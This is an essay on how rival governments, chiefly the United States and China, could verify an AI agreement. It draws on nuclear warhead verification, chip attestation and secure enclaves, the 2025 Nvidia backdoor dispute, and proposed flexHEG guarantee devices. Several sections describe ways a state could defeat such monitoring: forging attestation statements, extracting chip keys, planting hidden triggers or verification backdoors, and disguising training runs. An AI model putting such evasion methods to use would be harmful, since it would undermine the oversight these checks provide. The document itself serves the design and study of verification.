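Nuclear-armed states have tended to insist on making any equipment that measures their own warheads. Rivals can accommodate this by selecting equipment at random, or by dividing the instrument so that neither side supplies all of it.

In *A Modular Approach to Trusted System Design for Arms Control Treaty Verification*, Polack, Brubaker and colleagues (2020) proposed building detectors from separate modules, each with one simple job. Data would flow in only one direction, so the module that calculates the result couldn't send the detector a command to make it misbehave. If the two sides supplied alternate modules, each side would control the inputs and outputs of the other's modules. The designers also want to reduce the data before it reaches the processor. Sandia's earlier template instrument, TRIS, sorted gamma rays into 1,024 energy channels but used only 16 for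 its comparison.

In *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (2024), Brotz, Polack and colleagues went further by dividing the sensitive module itself between the two sides. The inspected side provides the hardware that handles the secret measurement, and the inspecting side provides the firmware, the program that runs on it. Each side also brings its own output unit, which receives only the non-sensitive result.

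The inspected side built the hardware, so it can be fairly sure that there is no hidden transmitter. The inspecting side knows what the firmware is supposed to calculate and reads the answer on its own unit, so a rigged display would not fool it. The inspecting side still has to examine the hardware, which might not run the firmware faithfully, and the inspected side still has to read the firmware, which might encode a secret in its answers. But each has less to check than if the other had supplied everything.

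For a tap in a Chinese data centre, this arrangement would mean Chinese circuits, an American program and two displays. It would be much harder if the program had to analyse a large AI model instead of a radiation spectrum. *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment* (Benz and Tolk, 2018) found that programmable components make it harder to assure both sides even in nuclear instruments.

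### What the governments built

According to Cliff and colleagues, the Trilateral Initiative's working group decided to accept plutonium in secret forms without trying to establish that it came from weapons, because trying to do so seemed too great a security risk. The group also had to consider how small a violation inspectors must be able to detect, a question Cankaya leaves open for AI. It treated the removal of about 1% of the monitored stock as a possible strategic change and planned its sampling around that figure, but never formally adopted it.

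The experts considered two ways to supply the equipment and preferred to let the states build it. The states would build several copies, and the IAEA would choose a sample to examine and put the rest under seal. The other option was for the IAEA to build the equipment and let the states review it, but a review might take 18 months.

Work on the resulting instrument, the AVNG, continued after the initiative ended. *AVNG* (Smith and Macarthur, 2019) records that the United States, Russia and the IAEA took part in the initial design, the United States paid for the instrument, and the Russian weapons laboratory VNIIEF built it. VNIIEF demonstrated it in 2009, after tests with Russian reference materials. The detectors occupied what was essentially a room, and the system relied more on software to control access to information than American systems had. This reliance on software fits poorly with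 the 2001 rules. MacArthur and colleagues counted the project as only a partial demonstration of joint development.

The initiative had already ended for mostly political reasons. The Americans wanted to submit whole pits, the plutonium cores of warheads, while the Russians wanted to melt theirs into two-kilogram balls first. Russia's representative at the IAEA could not get Moscow's permission to negotiate an agreement. New administrations in both countries then decided to "call it a success, and walk away", as Shea put it in the summary of a conference talk. By then nobody had settled how inspectors could be sure the equipment was unaltered, or what would happen if it detected an anomaly.

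Britain and Norway started their own project in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, so it had to be able to trust an instrument without learning how to make a weapon. Norwegian reviewers had warned that countries like theirs might not trust even a good information barrier that they had not helped develop. The two governments therefore agreed on a common design, and each built a prototype from ordinary commercial components.

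Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes how the two countries tested both prototypes in June 2009. They swapped roles, so Norway played a nuclear-armed state dismantling a bomb and Britain sent the inspectors. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the plutonium. The inspectors used the information barrier four times, and each time it confirmed the material.

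The host supplied all the equipment in the high-security area, and its staff took the measurements while the inspectors watched. The inspectors did not authenticate that equipment during the exercise. They did add their own dab of glitter in glue to each of the host's seals, then photographed and later compared the random patterns. Some of the seals peeled off the painted walls. At times the inspectors outnumbered the host's staff, so some inspectors could have taken measurements unsupervised.

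Both teams finished with high confidence that they had met their obligations, but none of their methods could prove that the object was the declared bomb. Specialists call this the initialization problem. If the first object is a fake, even perfect seals and cameras will only show that the same fake passed through every stage.

In a later exercise, in December 2010, Norwegians acted as inspectors at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. The hosts would not explain how the warhead container was made, and the inspectors learned too little about the room where they would use the detector. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that the inspectors could not judge whether the host could fake the measurement. Inspectors of a network tap would face the same difficulty if the operator refused to show them how its servers were wired.

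In 2012 Norway and the United Kingdom tested their instrument on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland, with inspectors from Euratom, Europe's nuclear safeguards authority, present. They then improved the calculation and tested it again in 2014 against internationally recognised samples. They wrote the software in two versions, one in a high-level programming language and one in low-level instructions close to the processor's own, to find out which would be easier to authenticate. They also published the algorithm so others could look for weaknesses, and Reistad, Syed and colleagues (2019) analysed its robustness and sensitivity. The two countries still described the instrument as a research tool and said it would be challenging to use in a real inspection.

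The United States and Britain could test their methods on actual warheads because a 1958 agreement allows them to share nuclear secrets. If an experimental method failed to hide something, the information went only to an ally allowed to have it. The US National Nuclear Security Administration's joint report with Britain covers their work from 2000 to 2015. In April 2001, they used both countries' instruments on warheads and components at the Atomic Weapons Establishment. They also held four major exercises on admitting inspectors to weapons sites between 2002 and 2011.

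They concluded that monitoring warheads and their dismantlement is technically feasible, but they were still working on how to keep track of objects and authenticate data. They had shown more convincingly than Britain and Norway that the measurements work, but had shown less about how adversaries could trust the equipment. The United States and China have no comparable agreement that would let them test an AI monitor on each other's most sensitive models, so they would have to start with models that neither needs to protect.

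### Avoiding the secret measurement altogether

*Attribute Verification and Information Barriers Design and Implementation* says the best way to protect data is never to acquire it. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), by the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak, describes a way to apply this idea to warheads. In cryptography, a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

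Their method compares each warhead with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. A beam of neutrons passes through the object, and detectors count the neutrons that reach them. Before the test, the owner secretly loads each detector with a starting count, chosen so that a genuine warhead would bring it up to a fixed total.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agreed total is 1,000 and a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons through to one detector. The owner loads that detector with 700. A genuine warhead then brings it and every other detector to about 1,000, so the inspectors see a uniform result that doesn't reveal the warhead's shape. If the owner has swapped some of the plutonium for a material that lets 450 neutrons through, that detector reaches 1,150.

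The owner might try to load 550 instead, to suit the fake. To prevent this, the owner has to provide two sets of loaded detectors, and the inspectors randomly choose which set to use on the reference warhead and which on the object under test. The false set has a 50% chance of being used on the reference warhead, which would expose the fraud. Over ten independent rounds, the owner's chance of escaping detection falls below one in a thousand.

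No computer ever holds the secret reading, which appeals to the inspected side, and the inspecting side doesn't have to trust a program that turns the reading into a light. But the method does not solve the initialization problem, because somebody still has to establish that the reference warhead is genuine. It also reveals information whenever the two objects don't match. Even a real warhead placed slightly out of position would leave a pattern that might contain design information.

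The 2014 results came from calculations. The researchers, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, said these showed that the method could distinguish altered objects well "while revealing zero information". In 2016 Kemp and colleagues proposed a related method that scrambles the measurement physically. It produces a kind of hash, like the fingerprints in AI commitments, without relying on electronics or software.

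### Simple and old electronics

Most instruments need electronics, but engineers can choose circuits that leave little room for alterations. Polack and colleagues describe an American radiation monitor whose circuit boards have only two layers, so inspectors can check them by eye and with X-rays. By contrast, many commercial detectors now have wireless links and smartphone connections, which make them far harder to accept near a warhead than the more limited models of twenty years earlier.

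A processor from the 1970s has a further advantage, because its designers could hardly have planned a hidden switch for an inspection that nobody had yet imagined. The 6502, used in early home computers such as the Apple II, has only a few thousand transistors, all large enough to examine under a microscope, while a modern AI chip has tens of billions.

Inspectors would still need to examine samples of old chips, because someone could put a new chip in an old package. The supply of old chips is also limited, and newly made ones would lack the protection of age. A processor that performs about a million steps a second can sort gamma rays, but it can't follow traffic between AI servers, where a single link may carry hundreds of billions of bits a second. In an AI monitor, old chips might at most operate a seal or the final pass/fail light.

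### What reached a treaty

Nuclear rivals accepted very little measuring equipment. As of 2020, according to Polack and colleagues, governments had used only one radiation detector under a treaty limiting nuclear weapons, a simple neutron counter that Sandia developed. Under the New START treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors used it to confirm that an object declared to be non-nuclear gave a neutron count below an agreed threshold. Under the earlier Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, they used it to distinguish a permitted Soviet missile with one warhead from a banned type with three.

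Neither treaty required the detector to confirm that an object was a warhead, and no other treaty had allowed such a measurement by 2020. Information barriers, divided supply and zero-knowledge measurements therefore have no record of use in treaty inspections. Some have been tried in laboratories, demonstrations and exercises, while others exist only as designs or calculations.

The work was not wasted. Polack and colleagues observe that treaty negotiations are too short to develop a specialised instrument from scratch, and that what the parties will allow can change while they negotiate. They therefore recommend having modules ready that engineers can quickly rearrange. If Washington and Beijing wait for an AI agreement before developing its monitors, they may have to settle for a rule that existing equipment can check.

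## Can chip companies' own security features convince a rival state?

Leading AI chips already have some features that could help check an agreement. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips both support *confidential computing*, a set of features that shield data during processing and let a chip attest which software it is running. Governments could begin using these features without waiting for a new device.

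Chip companies developed these features because customers wanted them. A hospital that rents servers, for example, may not want the cloud company to see its patients' records. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, Microsoft and OpenAI are working to bring confidential computing to everyday inference, as are Amazon and Anthropic. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) argued that this commercial demand could help pay for verification. A company could prove to customers and regulators that it follows security rules, and governments could later use the same kind of proof for international agreements. Aarne would extend the features from single chips to whole data centres and add tamper-evident cameras that outsiders could check. Most of the parts exist, but the industry has not agreed on common standards for them.

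### How a chip attests to its software

Suppose Chinese experts want to test an American company's model with secret questions. They will send the questions to a server in Virginia only if it runs an agreed program, which reports a score and then deletes the questions. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how a server can show this:

1. During manufacture, the maker burns unique secret numbers into the processor. The processor derives from them a private key, with which it signs messages, and a public key, with which anyone can check the signatures. The maker publishes a certificate confirming that the public key belongs to a genuine chip.
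2. As the server starts, it calculates a fingerprint of each layer of software before running it, from the lowest-level code up to the test program.
3. The experts send a random number. The processor signs a statement that contains the fingerprints and this number, so the operator can't reuse an old statement.
4. The experts check the signature against the maker's certificate, and the fingerprints against those of the agreed software. If the source code is public and always produces an identical program, they can build a copy and calculate the fingerprints themselves.
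5. If everything matches, they send the questions through an encrypted connection that only the attested software can read. The chip also encrypts the memory that the software uses, so the operator can't read the questions there.

Engineers call this protected space a *secure enclave*. On Nvidia's chips it slows the work by less than 5%.

The Chinese experts still have to trust the chipmaker. The lowest layers of processor software are secret, so nobody else can rebuild them. Trask and colleagues reply that these layers are identical for every customer, which prevents a cloud company from altering them to target one victim. But the chipmaker could put a weakness into every copy, or certify a chip that isn't genuine. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees fail if the cloud company and the chipmaker collude. A hospital can reasonably assume that they won't, but the Chinese experts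 would have to assume that two American companies would refuse to work together even if the US government ordered them to.

Attestation also covers only the chips that take part, so the inspecting side would still need other evidence, such as data from network taps, that nobody was training a forbidden model on other chips.

### What the demonstrations protected

In 2024 OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried out an enclave with staff from the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and Anthropic. In principle, Anthropic's model weights and the institute's test questions would both stay secret. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the trial in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. Each party stored its asset on its own servers, along with a fake version in the same format. A researcher used the fakes to write the test code, which both parties read and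 approved. The real assets then travelled over an encrypted channel to the enclave, which ran on an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100 in Microsoft's cloud. Nvidia and Microsoft ran the services that checked the attestation.

However, the "real" assets were stand-ins. The model was GPT-2, which OpenAI had published in 2019, and the questions were five rows from a public biology dataset. The researcher could also see the model's whole architecture, which a company would normally want to hide. The process took 28 minutes with everyone on the same call. Moving the assets, running the test and returning the results took only 71 seconds, and writing and approving the code took most of the rest.

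Harack later wrote that the partners had run code on "private data" from several organisations, and that the approach could already be applied at scale. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, however, says that the assets in the 2024 trial were public, and that two organisations had yet to protect their actual secrets from each other in this way.

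In 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an independent evaluator, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in an enclave. It used unpublished questions, on subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks, that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a similar test with its own questions. Google did not see the questions or the answers, and the evaluators did not see the model's weights.

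This was a much better test, but it depended heavily on Google, which owned the model, supplied the cloud and ran the services that signed and verified the attestation. The evaluators could not inspect everything because some of Google's code remained proprietary. AVERI knowingly accepted these limits, but a Chinese ministry testing an American model would have far less reason to accept them.

Both trials showed that willing partners could agree on a computation and run it. Neither was designed to test whether a hostile government could break in or forge the attestation. Every company that made the chips, ran the cloud or checked the attestation was American.

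### Why a rival may reject the same feature

The risk depends on who made the chips and where they are.

| Data centre | Chipmaker | What the inspecting side would fear | What the inspected side would fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the United States | American | Washington has the maker certify altered chips | The Chinese learn more than the agreed result |
| In China | American | Chinese specialists extract a chip's key and forge its statements | The chips contain hidden tracking or a remote off switch |
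| In China | Chinese | Beijing has the maker certify altered chips | The Americans learn more than the agreed result |

American officials would be in the same position with Huawei's chips as Chinese officials are with Nvidia's. Common standards would make the two companies' statements easier to compare, but each government would still depend on records kept by a company under the other government's control.

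The features have technical weaknesses too. Researchers have broken earlier enclaves by exploiting processors' internal workings, causing faults, and measuring side effects of a computation. Trask and colleagues noted in 2024 that such discoveries had helped engineers improve enclaves on ordinary processors, while enclaves on AI chips were still in public testing. But a government that inspects its rival's data centres can't assume that every flaw becomes public, because the inspected side may have the chips in its own buildings for years, along with specialists who can take some of them apart.

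The damage from one stolen key would depend on the claim being verified. A cheater would probably need thousands of keys to disguise a training run on thousands of chips, since the inspecting side could notice the same key being used for many machines. But a single forged statement could be enough to steal secret test questions.

Harack points out that nobody designed confidential computing to withstand the great powers, and thinks it might be foolhardy to assume it would hold if the United States or China tried hard to break it. Researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative would find it "unexpected" if industry reached the level of security that states demand in arms control. A chip company has to satisfy its customers, few of whom need protection from a hostile government that can also give the company orders.

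### The dispute over Nvidia's chips

In May 2025 members of both parties in the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, to stop companies from smuggling advanced AI chips into China. TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs* reported that the act would require chips to have a means of verifying their location before export. One method is to time a chip's reply to a server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore sends a chip a question and gets a reply within five milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away and can't be in mainland China. The chip has to sign its reply so that another machine can't answer for it, and the signature can use the same kind of key as attestation.

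On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip the company sold to China. TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025) quotes the regulator's statement, which cited American lawmakers' calls for chip tracking. The regulator also said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely. It did not name the experts or publish proof of a backdoor.

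Nvidia replied the following week in English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia denied that its chips had any such features and argued that they never should. It cited the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption chip with built-in access for the US government, in which researchers found serious flaws. It defended optional monitoring software used with the customer's knowledge and consent.

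Within sixteen months, monitoring was no longer optional for some customers. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that some cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US Commerce Department (CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*). The program on customers' servers collects data but changes nothing, and customers can read its code (TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri*, 2026). It sends the data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. So Nvidia makes the chips and runs the service that checks them, and the US government judges the results.

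This is not a backdoor or an off switch, and stopping smugglers is a legitimate aim. But a Chinese official could conclude that Nvidia will stand by its assurances about its chips only until the US government wants something different.

Congress may go further. The Senate included the Chip Security Act in its version of the annual defence bill, though the Trump administration had not endorsed it by 11 November (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). Congress was still considering location trackers on 3 December (Marketplace, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026). The act would locate chips but not disable them. Bill Foster, one of its sponsors, plans a stricter bill that would require every advanced processor to verify a licence before connecting (Infobae, *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista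 que sí puede rastrear*, 2026). If that bill became law and applied to exported chips, those chips would have something close to the remote control that the Chinese regulator described in 2025.

A second dispute concerned the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip. A US rule of January 2026 requires an independent laboratory to confirm the chips' technical capabilities before Nvidia can ship them to China (iTnews' *US approves Nvidia H200 chip exports to China*). The chips are assembled in Taiwan but pass through the United States on the way to China so that the US government can collect a 25% tariff (The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026)).

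Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) says that these conditions increased Chinese concern about tampering and backdoors. It adds that, from Beijing's perspective, accepting "unilateral testing" could mean recognising Washington's authority over supply-chain rules. The Chinese embassy in Washington said more generally that it opposed "blocking and restricting China".

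The chips pass through American territory shortly before delivery. Even if the laboratory only measures their performance, Chinese buyers cannot confirm from the finished chips that it did nothing else. Nuclear negotiators would recognise this problem, since whichever side inspects equipment last could tamper with it.

It is hard to tell how much of Beijing's resistance comes from fear of backdoors. Chinese customs officials blocked H200 imports in January without giving a reason, and observers could not tell whether Beijing was bargaining or wanted to help Chinese chipmakers (Antena 3, *Peste un milion de comenzi în aer. China blochează cipurile AI H200*), which supplied more than 41% of the AI accelerator chips shipped in the country in 2025. By August, China had approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent, case by case (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case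 import licenses*). So suspicion did not lead to a complete refusal, at least when Chinese companies wanted the chips' computing power. A verification feature would offer them no such benefit. If a security objection also protects a domestic industry, technical evidence alone is unlikely to resolve it.

### Could governments start with low-stakes claims?

Harack considers confidential computing probably good enough for work of low to medium sensitivity, such as commercial models, and expects better systems after a few years of research and engineering. Friendly governments already use confidential computing for modest purposes. England's disease registry and the US National Cancer Institute combine statistics in an enclave so that neither sees the other's raw numbers, according to the Government Digital Service's *Using privacy enhancing technologies to enable international data sharing*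 (2025).

Starting early would let governments practise approving programs together, which took up most of the time in the 2024 trial, and learn which standards they need. For the United States and China, a reasonable first claim to verify might be that a commercial model sold in both countries runs with its declared safeguards. If the attestation turned out to be false, customers would have been using a model without those safeguards, but neither government would have lost a military secret.

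Negotiators would have to consider both how secret the data are and how much depends on a claim being true. A commercial model may contain nothing a government needs to hide, but a false claim that thousands of chips are running only that model could conceal a forbidden training run. Attestation might therefore be suitable for checking a claim about the model's safeguards, but not as the main evidence that the chips are running nothing else, even in the same data centre.

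"Strengthen it later" also covers two different problems, technical weaknesses and dependence on whoever certifies the keys. Engineers can reduce the weaknesses by repairing flaws, publishing more of the code and making attacks harder, but this wouldn't remove the dependence. For that, governments would have to change who builds or controls the equipment, for example by using a jointly designed processor such as the proposed flexHEG, or a neutral data centre.

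Years of trouble-free use would not prove much either. A government that had learned to forge attestations would have little reason to risk revealing the method on a low-stakes claim, and would wait until the parties relied on the feature for something important. Before relying on it that way, the parties would need to let their own specialists attack it again, with the resources a determined state would bring.

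## Could rivals build one trusted device together?

If neither government will rely on a chip that the other's companies certify, the two could design and make one together. Data centres in both countries would then contain the same device, which would report on both in the same way.

If each side brought its own monitor, the American one might report a violation in a Chinese data centre while the Chinese one did not. The governments would first have to argue about whose monitor was right, and a cheat could exploit the delay. A shared device would give only one result, from equipment that both sides' engineers had examined before installation. The governments could still disagree about what the result meant, but neither could dismiss it as the product of the other side's machine.

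Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that, ideally, a trusted third party would look at everything and report only whether each side had kept the rules. They doubt that the major powers could find or create such an organisation, so they propose a device to do its job.

### How a flexHEG would work

They call the device a *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or flexHEG. The British research agency ARIA commissioned their three-part study of the idea. A flexHEG has two main components. The *guarantee processor* sits between an AI chip and everything outside it, and can read the data and instructions that pass in and out. It encrypts what leaves and signs statements about the AI chip's work. A *secure enclosure* surrounds the processor and the AI chip and protects them from tampering.

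Suppose the agreement limits how much computation may go into training a model. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe how the processors could keep count across thousands of chips:

1. The operator restarts every chip to clear its memory, and each guarantee processor sets its count to zero.
2. The processor counts the operations that its own chip performs.
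3. When the chip sends data to another chip, the processor attaches a list of every chip that contributed to the data, with a count for each.
4. The receiving processor merges this list with its own and keeps the higher count for each chip.
5. At the end, a processor adds up the list and signs a statement that the total is below the limit, without revealing the total.

The list prevents double counting. If chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back, a single running total on chip A would reach 5,000 because it would include chip A's 2,000 operations twice. The list gives the correct total of 3,000.

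An operator might also cheat by importing a half-trained model disguised as ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose that an auditor vouch for large imports, or that the operator wait about three months before using them. If the limit were 10^26 operations, a developer who wanted to reach 10^27 would have to combine ten runs and wait more than two years in total between them.

The processor can't detect what people do with a result. If someone uses a model to search for security flaws, the computation looks the same whether they intend to repair the flaws or exploit them.

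The best place for a guarantee processor is inside the AI chip, but Petrie and Aarne estimate that such chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace others at the frontier of AI. If chipmakers started at the beginning of 2027, that would happen between 2030 and 2034. A faster option is to replace the network interface controller, the part that connects a server to the network, because other companies can make it and the data already pass through it. But modern controllers handle up to 800 gigabits a second, and a part that fast is hard to keep simple. Petrie and Aarne would therefore prefer the guarantee processor to read data from a buffer and control the encryption, while other circuits do the fast work.

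The enclosure could be *tamper-evident*, so that inspectors can see if anyone has opened it, or *tamper-responsive*, so that if sensors detect tampering, the device erases the secret keys and perhaps permanently disables the AI chip. One type of sensor is a fine conductive mesh whose electrical properties change if someone cuts it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses a key that the device calculates from measurements of the enclosure. If someone opens the enclosure, even with the power off, the measurements change and the device can no longer produce the key.

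An enclosure for AI chips also has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip, and it is hard to repair because nobody may open it. Petrie and Aarne concede that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, though the cost of defeating each one is hard to estimate. Early versions would therefore still need cameras, seals and inspectors.

### Who could change the rules?

Engineers will find errors in the guarantee processor's program, and governments will want to change what it checks. The processor would accept a new program only if enough of the agreed parties, for example four out of five, had signed it. Small changes, such as adjusting a limit within a set range, could need fewer signatures.

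Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest a simple arrangement for a device that both reports and blocks forbidden work. A few major states or groups of states act as approvers, and all of them must sign any new rules. The rules expire after, say, three months, and a device without valid rules locks. If the approvers can't agree on new rules, a majority can extend the old ones.

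If the United States and China are the only approvers, a majority requires both. Either could refuse to sign and wait for the other's data centres to lock, which would be especially tempting for a government that had found a way to keep its own running. If one signature were enough for an extension, a government could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for some of its own chips. A third approver would make deadlock less likely, but any two could then pressure the other.

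These problems are much smaller if the device only reports. An operator whose rules have expired can no longer prove compliance, but its chips keep working. Aarne and Petrie also think that reporting alone would probably make an agreement more stable. In their simple model, a government has no reason to cheat as long as

*V* × (1 − *c*) × *w* < 1

Here *V* is the value of winning an AI race, on a scale where keeping the agreement is worth 1 and losing the race is worth 0. *c* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and *w* is the chance that the first to cheat wins if there is no catastrophe. If *V* is 1.5 and *c* is 10%, the agreement is stable as long as *w* is below 74%.

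A government that defeats a blocking device may get a long head start, because its rival's chips are still restricted. With devices that only report, the rival can respond as soon as it discovers the cheating, so *w* should be lower. The 74% figure is only an illustration, since it drops to 56% if *V* is 2, and nobody knows how either government would value winning. Still, the US and Chinese governments would both find it easier to accept a device that can't switch off their data centres.

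### What would "together" mean?

Joint development could mean anything from agreeing on a document to sharing a factory, and each arrangement answers a different fear.

| Arrangement | What the two sides would do | Fear it eases | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared specification | Agree on what the device must do, then build their own versions | The two countries' devices will apply different rules | Whether the other side's version follows the specification |
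| Shared design team | Design the device together and justify each choice | The other side's designers will plant a weakness | Whether the factory makes what the team designed |
| Parallel manufacture | Each make a processor, and put one of each in every device | The other side's processor will give false results | Hidden transmitters, and trust in the enclosure |
| Mutual factory access | Station inspectors in each other's factories | Someone will alter or swap parts during production | Alterations that inspectors can't see, and what they learn about the factory |

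A shared specification is the least intrusive arrangement, but each government must still worry about the other's equipment. A shared design team goes further. Aarne and Petrie point out that people have suspected America's National Security Agency of deliberately weakening two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Experts who review a finished design may miss such a weakness, whereas colleagues who help design it from the start can ask about the reasons for each choice. Aarne and Petrie think joint design matters most for the enclosure, because engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program follows its specification, but physical defences are much less suited to such proofs.

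Parallel manufacture resembles the divided supply that nuclear researchers proposed. All the data would pass through both sides' processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A false result from one processor would then be accepted only if the other gave the same result, though either side could still sabotage the device by making its processor give a different one. Aarne and Petrie suggest that duplication might raise the device's cost from 5% to 10% of the AI chip's, which is the most that Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept.

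Both sides would still have to trust the enclosure around the two processors. They could put one side's enclosure inside the other's. Alternatively, each could make the enclosures for its rival's chips, since it wants those to be hard to open. Aarne and Petrie wouldn't have each side make its rival's processors, because the maker could use a deliberate flaw to restrict the rival's chips.

Aarne and Petrie propose several checks for the factories. Machines would make only the approved design unless an international representative authorised a change. Cameras and at least one person from each bloc would watch production. Staff would distribute chips at random among laboratories for testing and send each customer a random selection of finished devices, so that nobody could steer an altered batch to a particular data centre. Laboratories would examine about one finished device in a thousand much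 more thoroughly. Intelligence agencies would be invited to attack the process and rewarded if they succeeded. Aarne and Petrie expect that even an imperfect version would make the factory a less attractive target than the finished devices.

### What might the rivals give away?

Close cooperation would also give each side access to the other's engineers, documents and production lines. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines the risks of such cooperation in four fields: verification, shared safety procedures, research infrastructure and AI model evaluation.

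Their first concern is that joint research might advance AI in general, or help one country catch up with the other. American officials could worry that Chinese engineers would use what they learned from a guarantee processor to design better AI chips.

Cooperation could also expose sensitive information. To develop verification hardware, engineers may need to know a lot about the chips it will monitor, and inspectors may notice a data centre's security measures. The Chinese government would have to consider whether American engineers were learning about weaknesses in Huawei's chips, and the US government would have the same concern about Chinese engineers and Nvidia's chips.

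A participant could also insert a weakness and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues call such a weakness a "verification backdoor", and suggest developing the technology in the open and offering large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw.

They nevertheless think rivals can work together more easily on verification and shared safety procedures than on infrastructure or evaluations. A method for confirming how much computation went into a model is unlikely to make the model more capable. The parties can often limit what they reveal to information they already share, much as the Open Skies Treaty let countries photograph each other's territory only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. Verification hardware that is separate from the AI chip may also require less knowledge of the chip. By contrast, general research infrastructure can help a rival build better AI,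 and tests for dangerous abilities can show a rival how to bring those abilities out. Cooperation is also particularly useful for verification because people are more likely to trust a tool that their own side helped develop.

This comparative judgement is based on argument and covers verification research as a whole, including audits and the labelling of AI-generated images. A jointly made security processor is one of the riskier projects in the field. The paper's historical example suggests starting with something simpler. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It could do so partly because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

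### Why is it hard to prove that a chip hides nothing?

Open development helps outsiders find weaknesses in a design, but publishing a design doesn't show what the factory made. A government would have to compare the finished chips with the published design.

Ordinary testing is no better at finding a hidden switch in a chip than in a nuclear instrument. A secret trigger 128 bits long would have about 3 × 10^38 possible values, and a laboratory trying a billion per second would need about 10^22 years to try them all.

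Specialists can instead photograph a chip's internal structure in great detail, but a complete examination destroys the chip, so they can never fully examine one that goes into service. They may also miss alterations in the chips they do examine. Cankaya cites an experiment in which researchers altered a chip without adding components or changing its layout, and he considers such changes nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope.

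If laboratories examine one device in a thousand and recognise every alteration they see, the calculation used for sampled jobs gives them a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 altered devices. The chance is below 10% for 100 altered devices and 0.1% for a single one. If the laboratories recognise only one in ten of the alterations they see, the chance for 1,000 altered devices also falls below 10%.

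How much this matters depends on the cheat's goal. An operator hiding a large training run needs many altered devices, so sampling gives the inspecting side some protection. But Aarne and Petrie note that stealing a powerful model may take only one compromised device, and the inspected side would almost certainly miss it. The inspected side could examine a larger share of the devices it receives, but it would still have to install ones it had not taken apart.

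Petrie and Aarne suggest using field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers configure after manufacture. Their regular structure may make irregularities easier to spot. Engineers can also lay out the same function in many ways, so someone at the factory can't easily predict what each part of the chip will do. This would make many hidden alterations impractical, but it would not prove that a chip has none.

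### Should researchers keep trying?

Cankaya advises researchers to give very low priority to processors that two rival states can both trust, partly because nuclear researchers have had limited success with them. Even a perfect guarantee processor would also need other electronics that both sides trust, such as the complex chips that turn light from an optical cable into data. Securing such parts well enough to satisfy just one government takes years, which is too slow for the near-term system he has in mind. He proposes instead that each side rely on its own processors and that the two share only simple optical parts.

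Petrie and colleagues are confident that "some variant" of flexHEG is feasible, though early versions may be less secure. They argue that a guarantee processor can be much smaller and simpler than an AI chip, and that its makers can publish the design without giving away trade secrets. Companies already want better protection for their models, so commercial versions could reveal flaws before governments depend on them. Anyone trying to cheat would usually have to defeat many devices while evading cameras, inspectors and intelligence agencies.

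The two positions overlap, since both rely on physical monitoring and a flexHEG with one processor from each side already reflects much of Cankaya's argument. They differ on whether specialists can rule out hidden functions in a processor powerful enough to be useful. For now the evidence favours Cankaya, because the case for flexHEG rests on plans and estimates. But research would be cheap compared with the data centres it might protect. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a working version would cost $10 million to $100 million, at most 1% of the price of the $10 billion of servers in the earlier example.

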